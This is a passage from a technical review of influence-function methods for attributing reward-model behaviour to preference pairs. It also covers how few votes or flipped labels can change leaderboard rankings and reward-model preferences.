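The first two terms are the correct contribution to the dot product. The last term is equally likely to be positive or negative, so it averages to zero. Over all the bins, the typical error for two nearly perpendicular gradients is about 1/256 of the product of their lengths, because 256 is the square root of the number of bins. This error is small enough to detect a cosine similarity of 0.1 but not one of 0.001.

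For 100,000 training pairs and 1,000 target pairs, computing and compressing the gradients took 11.1 hours and scoring took 92.3 seconds, compared with 28.8 hours for ordinary DataInf. The saving grows if a developer wants scores for several target sets, such as one for length and another for flattery, because the developer can reuse the compressed training gradients. DataInf's two passes both depend on the target, so the developer would have to rerun both for each set.

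In the sycophancy experiment, the compressed scores had a correlation of 0.93 with DataInf's. Min and colleagues describe the two sets of scores as very similar in the length experiment too. The two methods found biased labels about equally well in both experiments. Compression therefore adds little error to DataInf, but the comparison cannot reveal errors that the two methods share.

### Gradient dot products

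Replacing the Hessian with the identity matrix leaves only $-g_t^\top g_i$. One step of gradient descent on pair $i$, with step size $\eta$, changes the target loss by about $-\eta\,g_t^\top g_i$, so the dot product estimates the effect of training a little more on that pair. It does not account for how training on the other pairs would counteract this change.

TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, adds up these effects over checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training:

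$$-\sum_c\eta_c\,g_t(\theta_c)^\top g_i(\theta_c).$$

Here $\theta_c$ and $\eta_c$ are the parameters and step size at checkpoint $c$. The sum can reveal a wrong label even after the reward model has memorised it, because the pair's gradient was still large at earlier checkpoints. Computing the sum requires one gradient per pair at every checkpoint. The formula assumes plain gradient descent, but Fein and Aranguiz-Dias, for example, trained with AdamW, which rescales each parameter's step separately.

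Fein and Aranguiz-Dias compared dot products at the end of training with their conjugate gradient scores. The two rankings agreed strongly on the most harmful pairs, but barely more than expected by chance on the most helpful ones. The researchers suggest that the inverse Hessian is close to the identity around helpful pairs and that curvature matters more around harmful ones. But if that were true, the rankings should agree closely on the helpful pairs and less on the harmful ones. Errors from the 20-pair batches could also have caused the disagreement, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

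### Kronecker factors and random projections

K-FAC keeps more of the curvature by using the Hessian's structure. In an ordinary layer, the gradient of the weights is the product of the layer's input $a$ and the gradient $s$ at its output. K-FAC treats the layers as unrelated and assumes that $a$ and $s$ vary independently. Each layer's curvature is then approximated by the Kronecker product of two small matrices, the average of $aa^\top$ and the average of $ss^\top$. This product multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other. For a layer of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, the two matrices have 34 million entries in total, compared with $2.8\times10^{14}$ for the full curvature.

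Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC, a refinement of K-FAC, on pretrained language models. EK-FAC keeps the directions that K-FAC finds but remeasures the curvature along each one from the data. The compute-intensive matrix calculations happen once, and their results can be reused for every later target.

A preference pair fits this scheme less well than ordinary text. Its gradient sums products of inputs and output gradients over all the tokens of two responses, with opposite signs for the chosen and rejected responses. Kwon and colleagues add that EK-FAC depends heavily on the network's architecture, so applying it to LoRA takes extra work. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) applied EK-FAC to a fine-tuned model with three billion parameters, but the fine-tuning data were instructions with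 answers, not preference pairs.

Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, instead shrink the problem until an exact inverse is possible. They approximate the trained model by a linear one, which turns a classifier into logistic regression with gradients as its inputs. The Bradley-Terry loss suits this well, because the quantity to approximate is simply the margin and the inputs are the vectors $v_i$. A random matrix $P$ projects each $v_i$ to a short vector $\phi_i=P^\top v_i$, and the influence of pair $i$ on the margin of target $t$ is

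$$\phi_t^\top\Big(\sum_j\phi_j\phi_j^\top\Big)^{-1}\phi_i\,\big(1-\sigma(\Delta_i)\big).$$

This is the earlier formula for influence on a margin, but with projected gradients and without the weights $\sigma(\Delta_j)(1-\sigma(\Delta_j))$ in the Hessian. Park and colleagues found that dropping the weights made little difference. They average the scores over several models trained on random subsets of the data, then set the smallest scores to zero. For a large reward model, the extra training runs take the most compute.

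Projecting to too few dimensions can ruin the ranking. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) analyses projections from $d$ dimensions to $k$. The influence between related examples can shrink in proportion to $k/d$, while the bound on spurious influence between unrelated examples shrinks only with the square root of $k/d$. If $k$ is too small, TRAK's scores may no longer distinguish related examples from unrelated ones.

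There is no known test of EK-FAC or TRAK on the preference pairs used to train a reward model. *PRISM* (2026) comes close in one respect, since it defines the target using pairs of preferred and rejected examples, weighted by the model's own preference between the two responses. However, the training examples it scores are ordinary fine-tuning data.

### Sampling around the trained model

*Patterning in Practice* (2026) estimates influence on reward models without inverting any matrix. It draws many sets of parameters from the neighbourhood of the trained ones, favouring those with a low training loss. Suppose the probability of drawing $\theta$ is proportional to $e^{-L(\theta)}$, where $L$ is the summed training loss. Giving pair $i$ a small extra weight $\varepsilon$ then changes the average of a behaviour $m$ at the rate

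$$\frac{d\,\mathbb E[m]}{d\varepsilon}=-\operatorname{Cov}(m,\ell_i).$$

A pair is therefore helpful if its loss tends to be low in the same samples as the target loss. In the ten-comparison example, treating the loss as a parabola gives the weight a variance of $1/1.6=0.625$. The covariance between the weight and an opposing pair's loss is $0.8\times0.625=0.5$, which equals the influence function's estimate for removing that pair. The two methods can differ when the loss is not a parabola, because the samples also reflect its shape further from the minimum.

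The study measured the influence of pairs from Skywork-Reward-Preference v0.2, a public preference dataset, on separate parts of RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models. It then calculated a new weight for every training pair to produce a desired change in behaviour. Computing the scores requires only forward passes, which compute the rewards without gradients, but these must cover all the training and target pairs for every sampled set of parameters. Drawing the samples takes further computation.

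### Scores from forward passes

Zhang and colleagues reduced the work to a few forward passes per pair, for DPO rather than for a reward model. Their loss difference compares the current model $\theta$ with an auxiliary model $\theta'$ trained further on the target set:

$$\ell_i(\theta)-\ell_i(\theta')\approx g_i^\top(\theta-\theta').$$

If the extra training is one small step, $\theta-\theta'$ equals $\eta g_t$, and the loss difference is $\eta\,g_t^\top g_i$. Training on the target set therefore lowers a pair's loss when the pair's gradient has a positive dot product with the target gradient. This relationship weakens with longer training because the gradients change.

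The team tested it on the one-billion-parameter model Llama-3.2-1B, with 5,000 training pairs and 3,000 target pairs. Computing gradient-based scores took 9 hours 58 minutes on one H100 processor, while the forward passes took 4 minutes 59 seconds. The five minutes exclude training the auxiliary model. The ten hours also seem high for the method, at 4.4 seconds per training pair excluding the target gradients. Min and colleagues needed 0.4 seconds to compute and compress a gradient on a model eight times as large, so much of the gap may come from the implementation or the number of parameters included.

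On a model with 0.6 billion parameters, the loss difference correlated at 0.77 with the gradient-based scores. Zhang and colleagues call those scores exact, but the scores leave out the Hessian, so the correlation with a score that includes curvature could be lower.

Their other substitute, the implicit reward margin, is the difference between DPO's implicit rewards for the chosen and rejected answers. It correlated at 0.67 with the gradient-based scores on the one-billion-parameter model. Because it ignores the target set, it gives a pair the same score whether the target favours short answers or long ones. It also gives high scores to pairs with large margins, even though a pair's influence fades at large margins. The equivalent for reward models is the ordinary reward margin, and Min and colleagues used the probability calculated from it as a baseline for finding biased labels.

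Zhang and colleagues combined the two by keeping pairs with middling values of both. On the one-billion-parameter model, the overlap between this selection and the pairs with middling gradient-based scores was 0.77 after one epoch of training and 0.70 after two. An overlap of 1 would mean that the larger selection contained all of the smaller one. If the selections were large, chance could account for much of this overlap. Two random selections that each contain 64 per cent of the data, the share kept in several of the team's experiments, would overlap by 0.64 on average.

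The table compares the methods. The computational requirements exclude the initial training of the reward model, and the last column leaves out tests on DPO and other kinds of model.

| Method | Main assumption | Main cost | Largest reward model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction to LoRA weights | The other weights would stay fixed | None; reduces the cost of other methods | 8 billion parameters |
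| Conjugate gradients | Small batches represent the full Hessian | One iterative solution per target, then one gradient per pair | 1 billion |
| LiSSA | The series converges within the steps allowed | Often thousands of Hessian-vector products per target | None known |
| DataInf | The average of the inverses is close to the inverse of the average | Two gradients per pair for each target set | 8 billion |
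| DataInf with compression | As for DataInf, and compression preserves dot products | One gradient per pair, then seconds per target set | 8 billion |
| Gradient dot product | The data constrain all directions equally | One gradient per pair | 1 billion |
| TracIn | A few checkpoints represent the whole training run | One gradient per pair at each checkpoint | None known |
| EK-FAC | Layers are unrelated, and inputs vary independently of output gradients | Matrix calculations once per model, then one gradient per pair | None known |
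| TRAK | The reward is nearly linear around the trained parameters | Several training runs, with one gradient per pair for each | None known |
| Sampling | The samples represent the neighbourhood of the trained model | Drawing the samples, then one forward pass per pair for each | A model trained on Skywork pairs |
| Loss difference | Training on the target set acts like one small step | One short training run, then two forward passes per pair | None known |
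| Margin | Pairs that the model ranks correctly are helpful | One forward pass per pair | 8 billion |

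## How closely do the estimates match actual retraining?

Influence estimates match retraining closely in regularized linear models. In neural networks, agreement ranges from strong to nonexistent, depending on the network, the estimation method and the kind of retraining. No known study compares estimates with retraining on a neural reward model, so the evidence comes from image classifiers, language models and reinforcement learning.

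### Two checks against retraining

The direct check compares influence scores with leave-one-out effects for a few dozen training examples. Their correlation measures the method's accuracy. A Pearson correlation depends on the relative sizes of the effects, while a Spearman correlation depends only on their order. The order matters more to someone deciding which preference pairs to review first.

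Random variation between neural network training runs limits how strongly influence scores can correlate with the effects measured by retraining. Suppose the measured behaviour has a standard deviation of 1 between random seeds, and the true effects of individual pairs have a standard deviation of 0.01. Averaging ten runs for each removed pair reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 0.32. Even perfect influence scores would then have an expected correlation of only 0.03 with the measured effects, because almost all the differences between the measurements are noise.

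The linear datamodeling score, which Park and colleagues introduced with TRAK, reduces this problem by changing many examples at once. The researcher draws random subsets $S_1,\dots,S_K$ of the training data, all of the same size, and retrains on each one. The sum of the influence scores in a subset serves as the prediction for that subset:

$$\mathrm{LDS}=\rho\Big(\Big\{\sum_{i\in S_k}s_i\Big\}_{k=1}^{K},\ \big\{\bar m(S_k)\big\}_{k=1}^{K}\Big).$$

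Here $s_i$ is the estimated effect of giving pair $i$ more weight, $\bar m(S_k)$ is the measured behaviour averaged over several runs on subset $S_k$, and $\rho$ is the Spearman correlation. In the example above, suppose there are 15,000 pairs and each subset contains half of them. If the effects are additive, their totals have a standard deviation of 0.61 across subsets. With ten runs per subset, perfect estimates would reach a correlation of about 0.89. Testing 100 subsets takes 1,000 runs, the same as testing 100 single pairs.

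If the effects of individual pairs add up, the correlation between subset totals is, on average, the same as the correlation between individual scores and individual effects. In practice the effects do not add up exactly, and a pair usually matters more when half of the others are missing. Results from random halves also provide little information about the few most influential pairs, which are the ones a reviewer would read.

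### Different questions or inaccurate answers

A method's estimates can differ from retraining results because it estimates a different quantity, or because it estimates the same quantity inaccurately. Li and colleagues separated these causes using logistic regression on FashionMNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing. With regularization, this model has a single best set of parameters, so they could compute several kinds of influence exactly. They trained on 20,000 images and ranked 1,000 of them by their influence on each of 1,000 test images. They repeated the comparisons on a small convolutional network, whose loss is not convex.

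The table gives Kendall's τ, the share of image pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

| Rankings compared | Logistic regression | Convolutional network |
|---|---:|---:|
| Effect on loss vs effect on the correct class's lead over its closest rival | 0.747 | 0.944 |
| Effect on loss vs effect on the correct class's raw score | 0.408 | 0.501 |
| Removing an image vs adding 0.001 to its weight | 0.914 | −0.052 |
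| Removing an image vs adding 0.1 to its weight | 0.771 | 0.060 |
| One training step vs five steps | 0.957 | 0.970 |
| One training step vs the inverse-Hessian response | 0.043 | 0.058 |

The last row compares the effect of one extra training step on an image with the effect of reweighting the image slightly and letting the model converge again. In logistic regression, the two rankings agreed on the order of only 52 per cent of image pairs, little better than chance. Approximation error cannot explain this, because the researchers calculated both quantities exactly, apart from adding damping of 0.01 to the Hessian. Strong damping makes the inverse Hessian more like the identity matrix, so if anything it should have brought the rankings closer together.

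The rankings agreed more at the top, where they shared 38 per cent of their top 5 per cent of images, compared with 5 per cent expected by chance. Someone who reads only the highest-scoring examples might therefore see more agreement than the overall correlation suggests. A low correlation between gradient dot products and DataInf scores on a reward model would not show that either method is inaccurate.

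The choice of behaviour matters less for a reward model with a single target pair. The Bradley-Terry loss on that pair always falls as the margin rises, so ranking the training pairs by their exact effects on the loss gives the reverse of ranking them by their exact effects on the margin. This no longer holds for a target set with several pairs, because the average loss depends on how the margins are distributed as well as on their average.

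In logistic regression, removing an image and giving it slightly more weight produced similar rankings once the researchers had reversed the sign of one set of effects. With an added weight of 0.00001, τ was 0.980, but the signs matched for only 78 per cent of images. This may be because removing an image gives the others slightly more weight relative to the regularization penalty. That would shift every effect on a given test image by the same amount, changing the sign of small effects but not their order. For effects near zero, the division into harmful and helpful examples may therefore be less reliable than the ranking.

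In the convolutional network, the same comparison gave correlations near zero, and the signs matched for only 5 to 11 per cent of images, whereas unrelated effects would match about half the time. Unfinished training could explain this. If further training lowers the loss on a test image whichever training image the researchers change, nearly all the original effects have the same sign, so reversing the signs of one set makes the two sets disagree. These two rows of the table may therefore reflect continued training more than the difference between removal and reweighting.

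To measure approximation error, Li and colleagues compared each first-order estimate with the exact answer to the same question. Agreement fell as the training step grew from 0.01 to 1, except when they measured the correct class's raw score, which is linear in the parameters. Agreement also fell as the added weight grew.

Calculating exact influence for language models would have taken too much computation, so the researchers planted errors in the training data of Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters. Of 5,000 science questions, 500 had wrong answers and 500 had explanations taken from other questions. Methods that measured influence on the answer found the wrong answers with an average precision of 0.64 to 0.94. When the same methods measured influence on the explanation's loss, they scored 0.11 to 0.13, close to the score of about 0.1 expected from guessing. For the mismatched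 explanations, gradient dot products did better with the explanation's loss (0.60) than with the answer's margin (0.24). The experiment shows how much the results for a large model depend on which behaviour is measured, but it does not test the scores against retraining.

### Deep networks and unfinished training

The best-known critique of influence functions is *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020). They first tested a network for classifying iris flowers that was small enough that they could invert the exact Hessian. The influence scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.97 with the effects of retraining when they trained the network with weight decay, but only 0.51 without it. Widening the network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56.

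On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the estimates were less accurate for larger networks. For the test image with the highest loss, the correlation between the estimates and the results of retraining was 0.87 in a network with 2,600 parameters and 0.22 in ResNet-50, a much deeper network. Accuracy also varied between datasets and test images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the correlation for ResNet-50 was 0.36 for the test image with the highest loss but only 0.09 for one with a median loss. These correlations were calculated from the 40 most influential training images. In a separate experiment with the small MNIST network, the estimates were less accurate for less influential training images.

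On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images, all the correlations were below 0.15. The retraining method may partly explain this. Basu and colleagues removed an image and continued training the finished model for two epochs. When they continued training for two epochs without removing anything, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679. Extra training could therefore change the model more than removing one image did.

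The ten comparisons worked by hand show how this happens. The best weight is 1.386, but suppose training stopped at 1. If a researcher removes one opposing pair and then trains to the new minimum, the weight rises by 1.079, to 2.079. Training to the minimum with all ten pairs would have raised it by 0.386, so removing the pair accounts for the other 0.693. The influence function, calculated at a weight of 1, predicts a rise of 0.372. Comparing this prediction with 1.079 instead of 0.693 makes it look much less accurate than it is.

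Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the disagreement with retraining into five parts:

- **Warm start:** the estimate describes a change near the finished model, but retraining from scratch may reach a different minimum.
- **Proximity:** damping penalises movement away from the finished parameters, and ordinary retraining does not.
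- **Non-convergence:** retraining includes the effect of further training if the original run stopped early.
- **Linearization:** the estimate follows a straight line, but the true response curves.
- **Solver error:** methods such as LiSSA only approximate the inverse Hessian.

Only linearization error and solver error are inaccuracies in the estimate. The rest of the disagreement arises because the estimate and retraining measure different things, and this accounted for most of the disagreement in every neural network the team tested. The networks ranged from small regression models to a two-layer language model, in which non-convergence contributed the most.

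The team therefore proposed a different reference, the proximal Bregman response. For a reward model with finished parameters $\theta^s$, removing pair $i$ would mean finding the parameters that minimise

$$\frac1n\sum_j D_j(\theta,\theta^s)-\frac1n\ell_i(\theta)+\frac\lambda2\|\theta-\theta^s\|^2.$$

The Bregman divergence $D_j$ measures how far the prediction for pair $j$ has moved. With the Bradley-Terry loss, using it amounts to replacing every label with the probability that the finished model assigns to it. If the finished model gives the chosen response a 70 per cent chance of winning, the target becomes 70 per cent. The finished model is already optimal for these targets, so further training on them would not reduce the loss. Subtracting $\ell_i$ then removes the pair's original label. In the ten-comparison example with training stopped at 1 and no damping, the weight rises by 0.465,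 which is much closer to the estimate of 0.372.

Bae and colleagues removed random training images from networks trained on MNIST and compared the predicted changes in test loss with three references. In AlexNet, a convolutional network, the Pearson correlation was −0.16 with retraining from scratch, 0.51 with continued training and 0.99 with the proximal Bregman response. In ResNet-20 the values were 0.09, 0.02 and 0.81. They tested only 20 removals per network, so a correlation near zero has a standard error of about 0.23. Removing random images also tends to have little effect, so noise could explain some of the poor match with retraining.

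Later work, including *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, has adopted this interpretation. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the damped score as the exact influence on a different object. This is true of the rate of change at zero change in an example's weight, but removing the example completely still introduces linearization error. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still concludes that the original form of influence functions performs poorly in practice.

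Whether the proximal Bregman response is a good enough reference depends on what the developer plans to do. Bae and colleagues argue that finding mislabelled examples does not require exact leave-one-out effects, and that continued training is a nuisance that should be excluded. This is persuasive for someone who wants to understand a finished reward model. But a developer who plans to delete pairs and retrain from scratch needs to know how the retrained model will behave, and a correlation of 0.99 with the proximal Bregman response does not guarantee that the estimates will predict this.

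### Better solvers and larger models

More accurate calculations can also improve the match with retraining. In *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) used EK-FAC to speed up a LiSSA-style series, reducing the steps needed from thousands to hundreds. Their linear datamodeling scores were around 0.5 in many settings, and averaging influence scores over models trained with different seeds often raised this to 0.6. For a convolutional network, the method with averaging scored 0.6, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC alone.

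These gains suggest that solver error matters more than it seemed in 2022. However, Bae and colleagues measured how far the networks' outputs moved apart on the training data, while Wang, Nguyen and colleagues measured how well the scores ranked the results of retraining. A small difference in outputs can still change a ranking.

Directions of low curvature were also essential for good estimates in the 2025 experiments. Stopping the series early suppresses those directions, as extra damping would. DataInf also corrects poorly for differences in curvature, so a more accurate solver might improve its rankings too. No published experiment has tried this on a reward model.

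*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) is the main critique of these estimates for large language models. The researchers fine-tuned two seven-billion-parameter models on mixtures of harmful and harmless examples, then tried to identify which training examples had most influenced a harmful response. On Llama 2, DataInf ranked a harmful example first for 92.5 per cent of test prompts when half the training examples were harmful, but for only 7.3 per cent, about the rate expected from random choice, when 8 per cent were harmful. The simpler method of comparing the model's internal representations of the examples ranked a harmful one first for more than 97 per cent of prompts in both cases.

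The team blamed errors in the inverse Hessian, uncertain convergence and the possibility that a change in parameters may not produce a corresponding change in behaviour. Their test assumed that the harmful examples were the most influential. This is plausible, but they did not check it by removing single examples and retraining. Representation similarity also has an advantage when the right answer is a training example that resembles the test prompt. The results give reason for caution about using DataInf to search for rare examples, but they do not measure its error in predicting leave-one-out effects.

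In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) re-examined the experiments behind these critiques, including the metrics and procedures for validating the estimates. Li and colleagues later argued that a ranking should be compared only with a reference that measures the same thing.

### What direct tests show

*RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports a direct leave-one-out test on FrozenLake, a small game in which an agent learns to cross a grid. The test uses online reinforcement learning, in which the agent generates its own training data as it plays. Removing one record therefore changes both the next training step and the data the agent collects afterward. The full RL-IF method estimates both effects, while a simpler version ignores the change in later data.

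The researchers used 256 retraining runs to estimate the effects of removing single examples over two rounds of training. The Pearson correlation with these effects was 0.687 (standard error 0.041) for the full method, 0.538 (0.165) for TracIn and 0.461 (0.161) for the simpler version of RL-IF. The full method's lead over TracIn is smaller than TracIn's standard error, so the experiment does not establish which is better. It does show that first-order estimates can correlate fairly well with true single-example effects in a small task, even when training is noisy.

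On two harder tasks that simulate walking and running robots, the researchers judged the results of removing single records too noisy to be useful, so they calculated linear datamodeling scores instead. For each task, they removed 100 random subsets of 4,096 records and retrained 32 times per subset (3,200 runs). They averaged the results over three seeds. The full method scored 0.19 and 0.22, compared with 0.06 and 0.14 for TracIn. Preference data for a reward model are normally fixed before training, which removes one source of noise, but a large reward model has far more parameters than these agents.

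*Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (Xu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports a very different result. The team divided data from three domains into small batches and compared each batch's average influence with the effect of removing the batch and retraining. The rank correlations were −0.94 for code, −0.98 for general instructions and −0.88 for mathematics. The model was logistic regression with only 12 training examples per domain, and the team suggested that the small sample and the Hessian approximation explained the negative correlations.

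A difference in sign may be a better explanation. Xu and colleagues' influence formula estimates how much extra weight on an example raises the validation loss, so a useful example gets a negative score. Their retraining measure is the usefulness lost when a batch is removed, so a useful batch gets a positive value. Accurate scores should therefore correlate strongly and negatively with the retraining values, unless the team's code reverses one of the signs. Regularized logistic regression is also the setting where influence functions usually work best. If this reading is right, the estimates were accurate, and the team made their combined price worse by counting high influence scores in a batch's favour.

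### The missing test on a reward model

No known study has tested influence scores on a neural reward model against leave-one-out retraining. Min and colleagues could not compute exact influence, so they judged their scores by how well the scores identified biased labels. For DPO, Zhang and colleagues define a pair's value by its leave-one-out effect, but they estimate that effect with an influence function instead of retraining.

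A test on a smaller reward model looks feasible. Retraining Fein and Aranguiz-Dias's model on 100 random halves of the data, with ten seeds for each half, would take about three and a half days on one machine. This assumes ten minutes for a full run, as earlier, and half that time for half the data. The same runs could test DataInf, gradient dot products and conjugate gradients, because retraining does not depend on which method produced the scores. Removing a few dozen of the highest-scoring pairs one at a time would also check the estimates for the pairs that a reviewer would read first, though measuring their effects might take many more seeds.

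## Can a handful of pairs decide what a reward model prefers?

A handful of pairs can decide which of two closely scored responses a reward model prefers. Reversing a preference that most of the data supports requires changing far more pairs, and that number grows with the dataset. The best evidence of fragility comes from chatbot leaderboards, where researchers searched for the votes that most affected a single ranking. Studies of neural reward models trained on data with many wrong labels provide the best evidence of robustness. In those studies, most of the errors were random and the results were averaged over thousands of comparisons.

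### Searching for the most damaging votes

Huang and colleagues asked how few votes someone would have to remove from a leaderboard to change which chatbot comes first. Chatbot Arena's 57,477 votes contain about 1.65 billion possible sets of two. Refitting the chatbots' scores without each set is impractical, so the researchers used influence scores to narrow the search.

A Bradley-Terry leaderboard is a linear reward model in which the only feature of a response is which chatbot wrote it. The vector $v_i$ for a vote has a 1 for the winner, a −1 for the loser and zeros elsewhere. The gap between the leading chatbot's score and a rival's is a margin, so the usual formula for a pair's influence on a margin estimates how much removing a vote would narrow that gap.

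First-order effects add up, so the $k$ votes with the largest individual effects also have the largest predicted joint effect. The search takes four steps:

1. Fit the scores to all the votes.
2. Take the leader and its closest rival, and calculate each vote's effect on the gap between them.
3. Remove the votes that do most to keep the leader ahead.
4. Refit the scores exactly without those votes. If the leader is still ahead, repeat the search with the next closest rival.

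With about 50,000 votes, this took less than three minutes on an ordinary computer. Because of the exact refit, every reported change in the ranking is real, even if the influence scores were inaccurate. The search can still miss smaller sets, because several votes can have a large effect together even if none does alone. The numbers in the table are therefore upper limits on the smallest number of removals that would change the leader.

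| Dataset | Who judged | Votes or games removed | Share of the data |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | Game results | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | People | 28 of 29,845 | 0.094% |
| Webdev Arena | People | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | People | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
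| MT-bench | Language model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| ATP tennis | Match results | 6 of 278 | 2.16% |
| MT-bench | People | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

Lower positions could be just as fragile. In the human votes from Chatbot Arena, removing one vote swapped the chatbots in 10th and 11th place, and removing three swapped those in 5th and 6th. Moving a chatbot out of the top three required removing 29 votes. Replacing human judges with a language model did not make the rankings consistently more or less fragile.

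### Why two votes were enough

The two votes at the top of Chatbot Arena were both losses by one of the two leading GPT-4 versions to much weaker chatbots. One user had asked how to make an installable Python package, and the other wanted ideas for C++ projects to put on a CV. GPT-5.1, which the researchers used as a judge, found the GPT-4 answer clearly better both times. The votes may well have been odd, but the influence scores cannot show that because the fit uses neither the prompts nor the answers. Any other vote with the same two chatbots and the same result would have had the same influence.

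Two votes were enough mainly because the top two scores were almost equal. A rough calculation with assumed figures shows how close they would have to be. Suppose a chatbot has taken part in 4,000 comparisons, each adding 0.15 to the curvature for a total of 600, and the other chatbots' scores stay fixed. Removing a loss to an opponent that the chatbot had a 95 per cent chance of beating raises its score by about $0.95/600=0.0016$, so two such removals close a gap of 0.0032. With that gap, the model predicts that the leader would beat the runner-up in 50.08 per cent of direct comparisons. The standard error of a score based on 4,000 such comparisons would be about 0.04, more than ten times the gap, so data like these could not establish which chatbot was better even before any votes were removed.

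Huang and colleagues tested the role of the gap by deleting the leader's closest rivals from the data. Without the second-placed chatbot, changing the leader required removing 38 votes. Without the chatbots in second to fifth place, it required removing 63, which is far more than two but only about 0.1 per cent of the original votes.

MT-bench was much more robust. It uses 80 carefully designed questions, and most of its human judges were graduate students. The researchers suggest that expert judges and more demanding questions separate chatbots more clearly. However, MT-bench compares only six chatbots, and the top two may have been further apart in ability. The comparison cannot distinguish between these explanations.

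Chatbot Arena also publishes a ranking in which chatbots can share a place if their confidence intervals overlap. It took the removal of 29 votes, or 0.05 per cent of the total, to change which chatbots shared first place. Confidence intervals therefore made the ranking harder to change, but a small set of chosen votes could still change it, because a confidence interval describes how much a score would vary between random samples, not how much it depends on the most influential votes in one sample.

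Removing votes at random had much less effect. The researchers removed a random 1 per cent of the votes, about 575, in each of 100 trials. The leader of Chatbot Arena stayed the same in 77 trials, and the leaders of all the other datasets did so in every trial. So removing two particular votes can change the leader even when removing hundreds at random does not.

### From leaderboards to reward models

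The figure of 0.003 per cent does not carry over to a neural reward model. A leaderboard fits one score per chatbot, so it estimates a few dozen scores from tens of thousands of votes. A neural reward model calculates its scores from the text and often has more parameters than training pairs. It also has no first place, and the nearest equivalent is the sign of the margin between two particular responses.

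A reward model's many parameters make it more sensitive to single pairs than a leaderboard is, because one unusual pair may be the only evidence about responses of its kind, whereas every leaderboard score rests on many votes. This sensitivity is harder to demonstrate in a neural reward model, because retraining it on the same data with a new random seed can reverse a close comparison, while refitting a leaderboard to the same votes always gives the same scores. The last step of a search for the most damaging pairs would therefore need several retraining runs, instead of the one refit that a leaderboard needs.

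### Random label flips in neural reward models

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested how flipping labels before training affects neural reward models. The training data were 160,800 pairs from HH-RLHF, a public collection of conversations that people had judged for helpfulness and harmlessness. Wu flipped 0, 10, 20, 30 or 50 per cent of the labels at random and, at each level, trained an 86-million-parameter reward model with five random seeds and a two-billion-parameter model with three. The models were then tested on a separate set of 8,552 pairs with unchanged labels.

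Accuracy on the test pairs fell only slightly at first. For the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10 per cent of the labels flipped, 2.5 points with 20 per cent and 4.5 points with 30 per cent. With half flipped, the labels carried no information, and accuracy fell by 17.4 points to the level of guessing. The average margin shrank much sooner. Wu fitted a curve through the five levels of flipping and estimated that the margin halved with 16.3 per cent of labels flipped for the smaller model and 32.6 per cent for the larger one.

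The Bradley-Terry model explains why margins shrink before accuracy falls. Suppose a share $p$ of the labels favours one kind of response over another, and someone flips a random share $s$ of all the labels. The expected new share is

$$p' = \tfrac12+(1-2s)\big(p-\tfrac12\big).$$

Random flips pull the share towards one half, but it crosses one half only if $s$ exceeds 50 per cent. With plenty of data, the reward model therefore still prefers the same kind of response, but by a smaller margin. If 80 per cent of the labels originally favour a feature, the margin is 1.386. Flipping 10 per cent of the labels reduces it to 1.05, and flipping 22 per cent halves it.

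The formula also shows that if a reward model fits the label shares exactly, its margins halve by the time 25 per cent of the labels are wrong, however large they were initially. The larger model's figure of 32.6 per cent is higher, and this needs explaining. Wu trained for only one pass through the data, so the margins may not have reached the values that the labels would support. The fitted curve is also uncertain near 32.6 per cent, because Wu tested no level between 30 and 50 per cent. The result is therefore weak evidence that larger reward models resist wrong labels better.

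### The comparisons that changed

Many individual judgements can change while average accuracy stays almost the same. With 10 per cent of the labels flipped, the smaller reward model disagreed with its clean counterpart on 11.3 per cent of the test pairs, or about 966, but it got only about 77 fewer pairs right. About 522 judgements must therefore have gone from right to wrong and 445 from wrong to right. The clean model had been right on only 54 per cent of the pairs that changed, which suggests that most of them were close calls.

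Some of these changes would probably have happened anyway. Wu does not report how often two clean models with different seeds disagree, so the 11.3 per cent combines the effect of the wrong labels with ordinary variation between training runs. The share rose to 20.4 per cent with 30 per cent of the labels flipped and to 43.7 per cent with half flipped, so the wrong labels clearly mattered at higher levels, but the effect of the first 10 per cent is less certain.

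Flipping labels also strengthened the correlation between reward and response length, from 0.16 for the clean model to 0.22 with 10 per cent of the labels flipped and 0.29 with 30 per cent. With half the labels flipped, the rank correlation between reward and length was 0.39. Labels at that point are random and cannot teach a preference for long answers, so this tendency may come from the original language model or from the way the network processes text. Such tendencies affect the ranking more when the labels provide less evidence, especially between responses with similar scores.

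Wu also tested the reward models with best-of-$N$ selection. A language model wrote 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and each reward model picked the response it scored highest from the first 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64. The clean reward model then scored the choices. Choosing with a clean model raised this score by 0.335, and the gain shrank as the share of flipped labels rose. With half the labels flipped, the gain was effectively zero, so the choices were no better than random.

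Every corrupted reward model gave its own choices higher scores as the number of candidates grew. This was bound to happen, because the highest of 64 scores can never be lower than the highest of the first 32. A developer who watched only those scores would see an improvement even if the rewards were meaningless. The judge was also a reward model, so the gains measure agreement with the clean model rather than how much people would like the responses.

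### Flipping clear pairs or close ones

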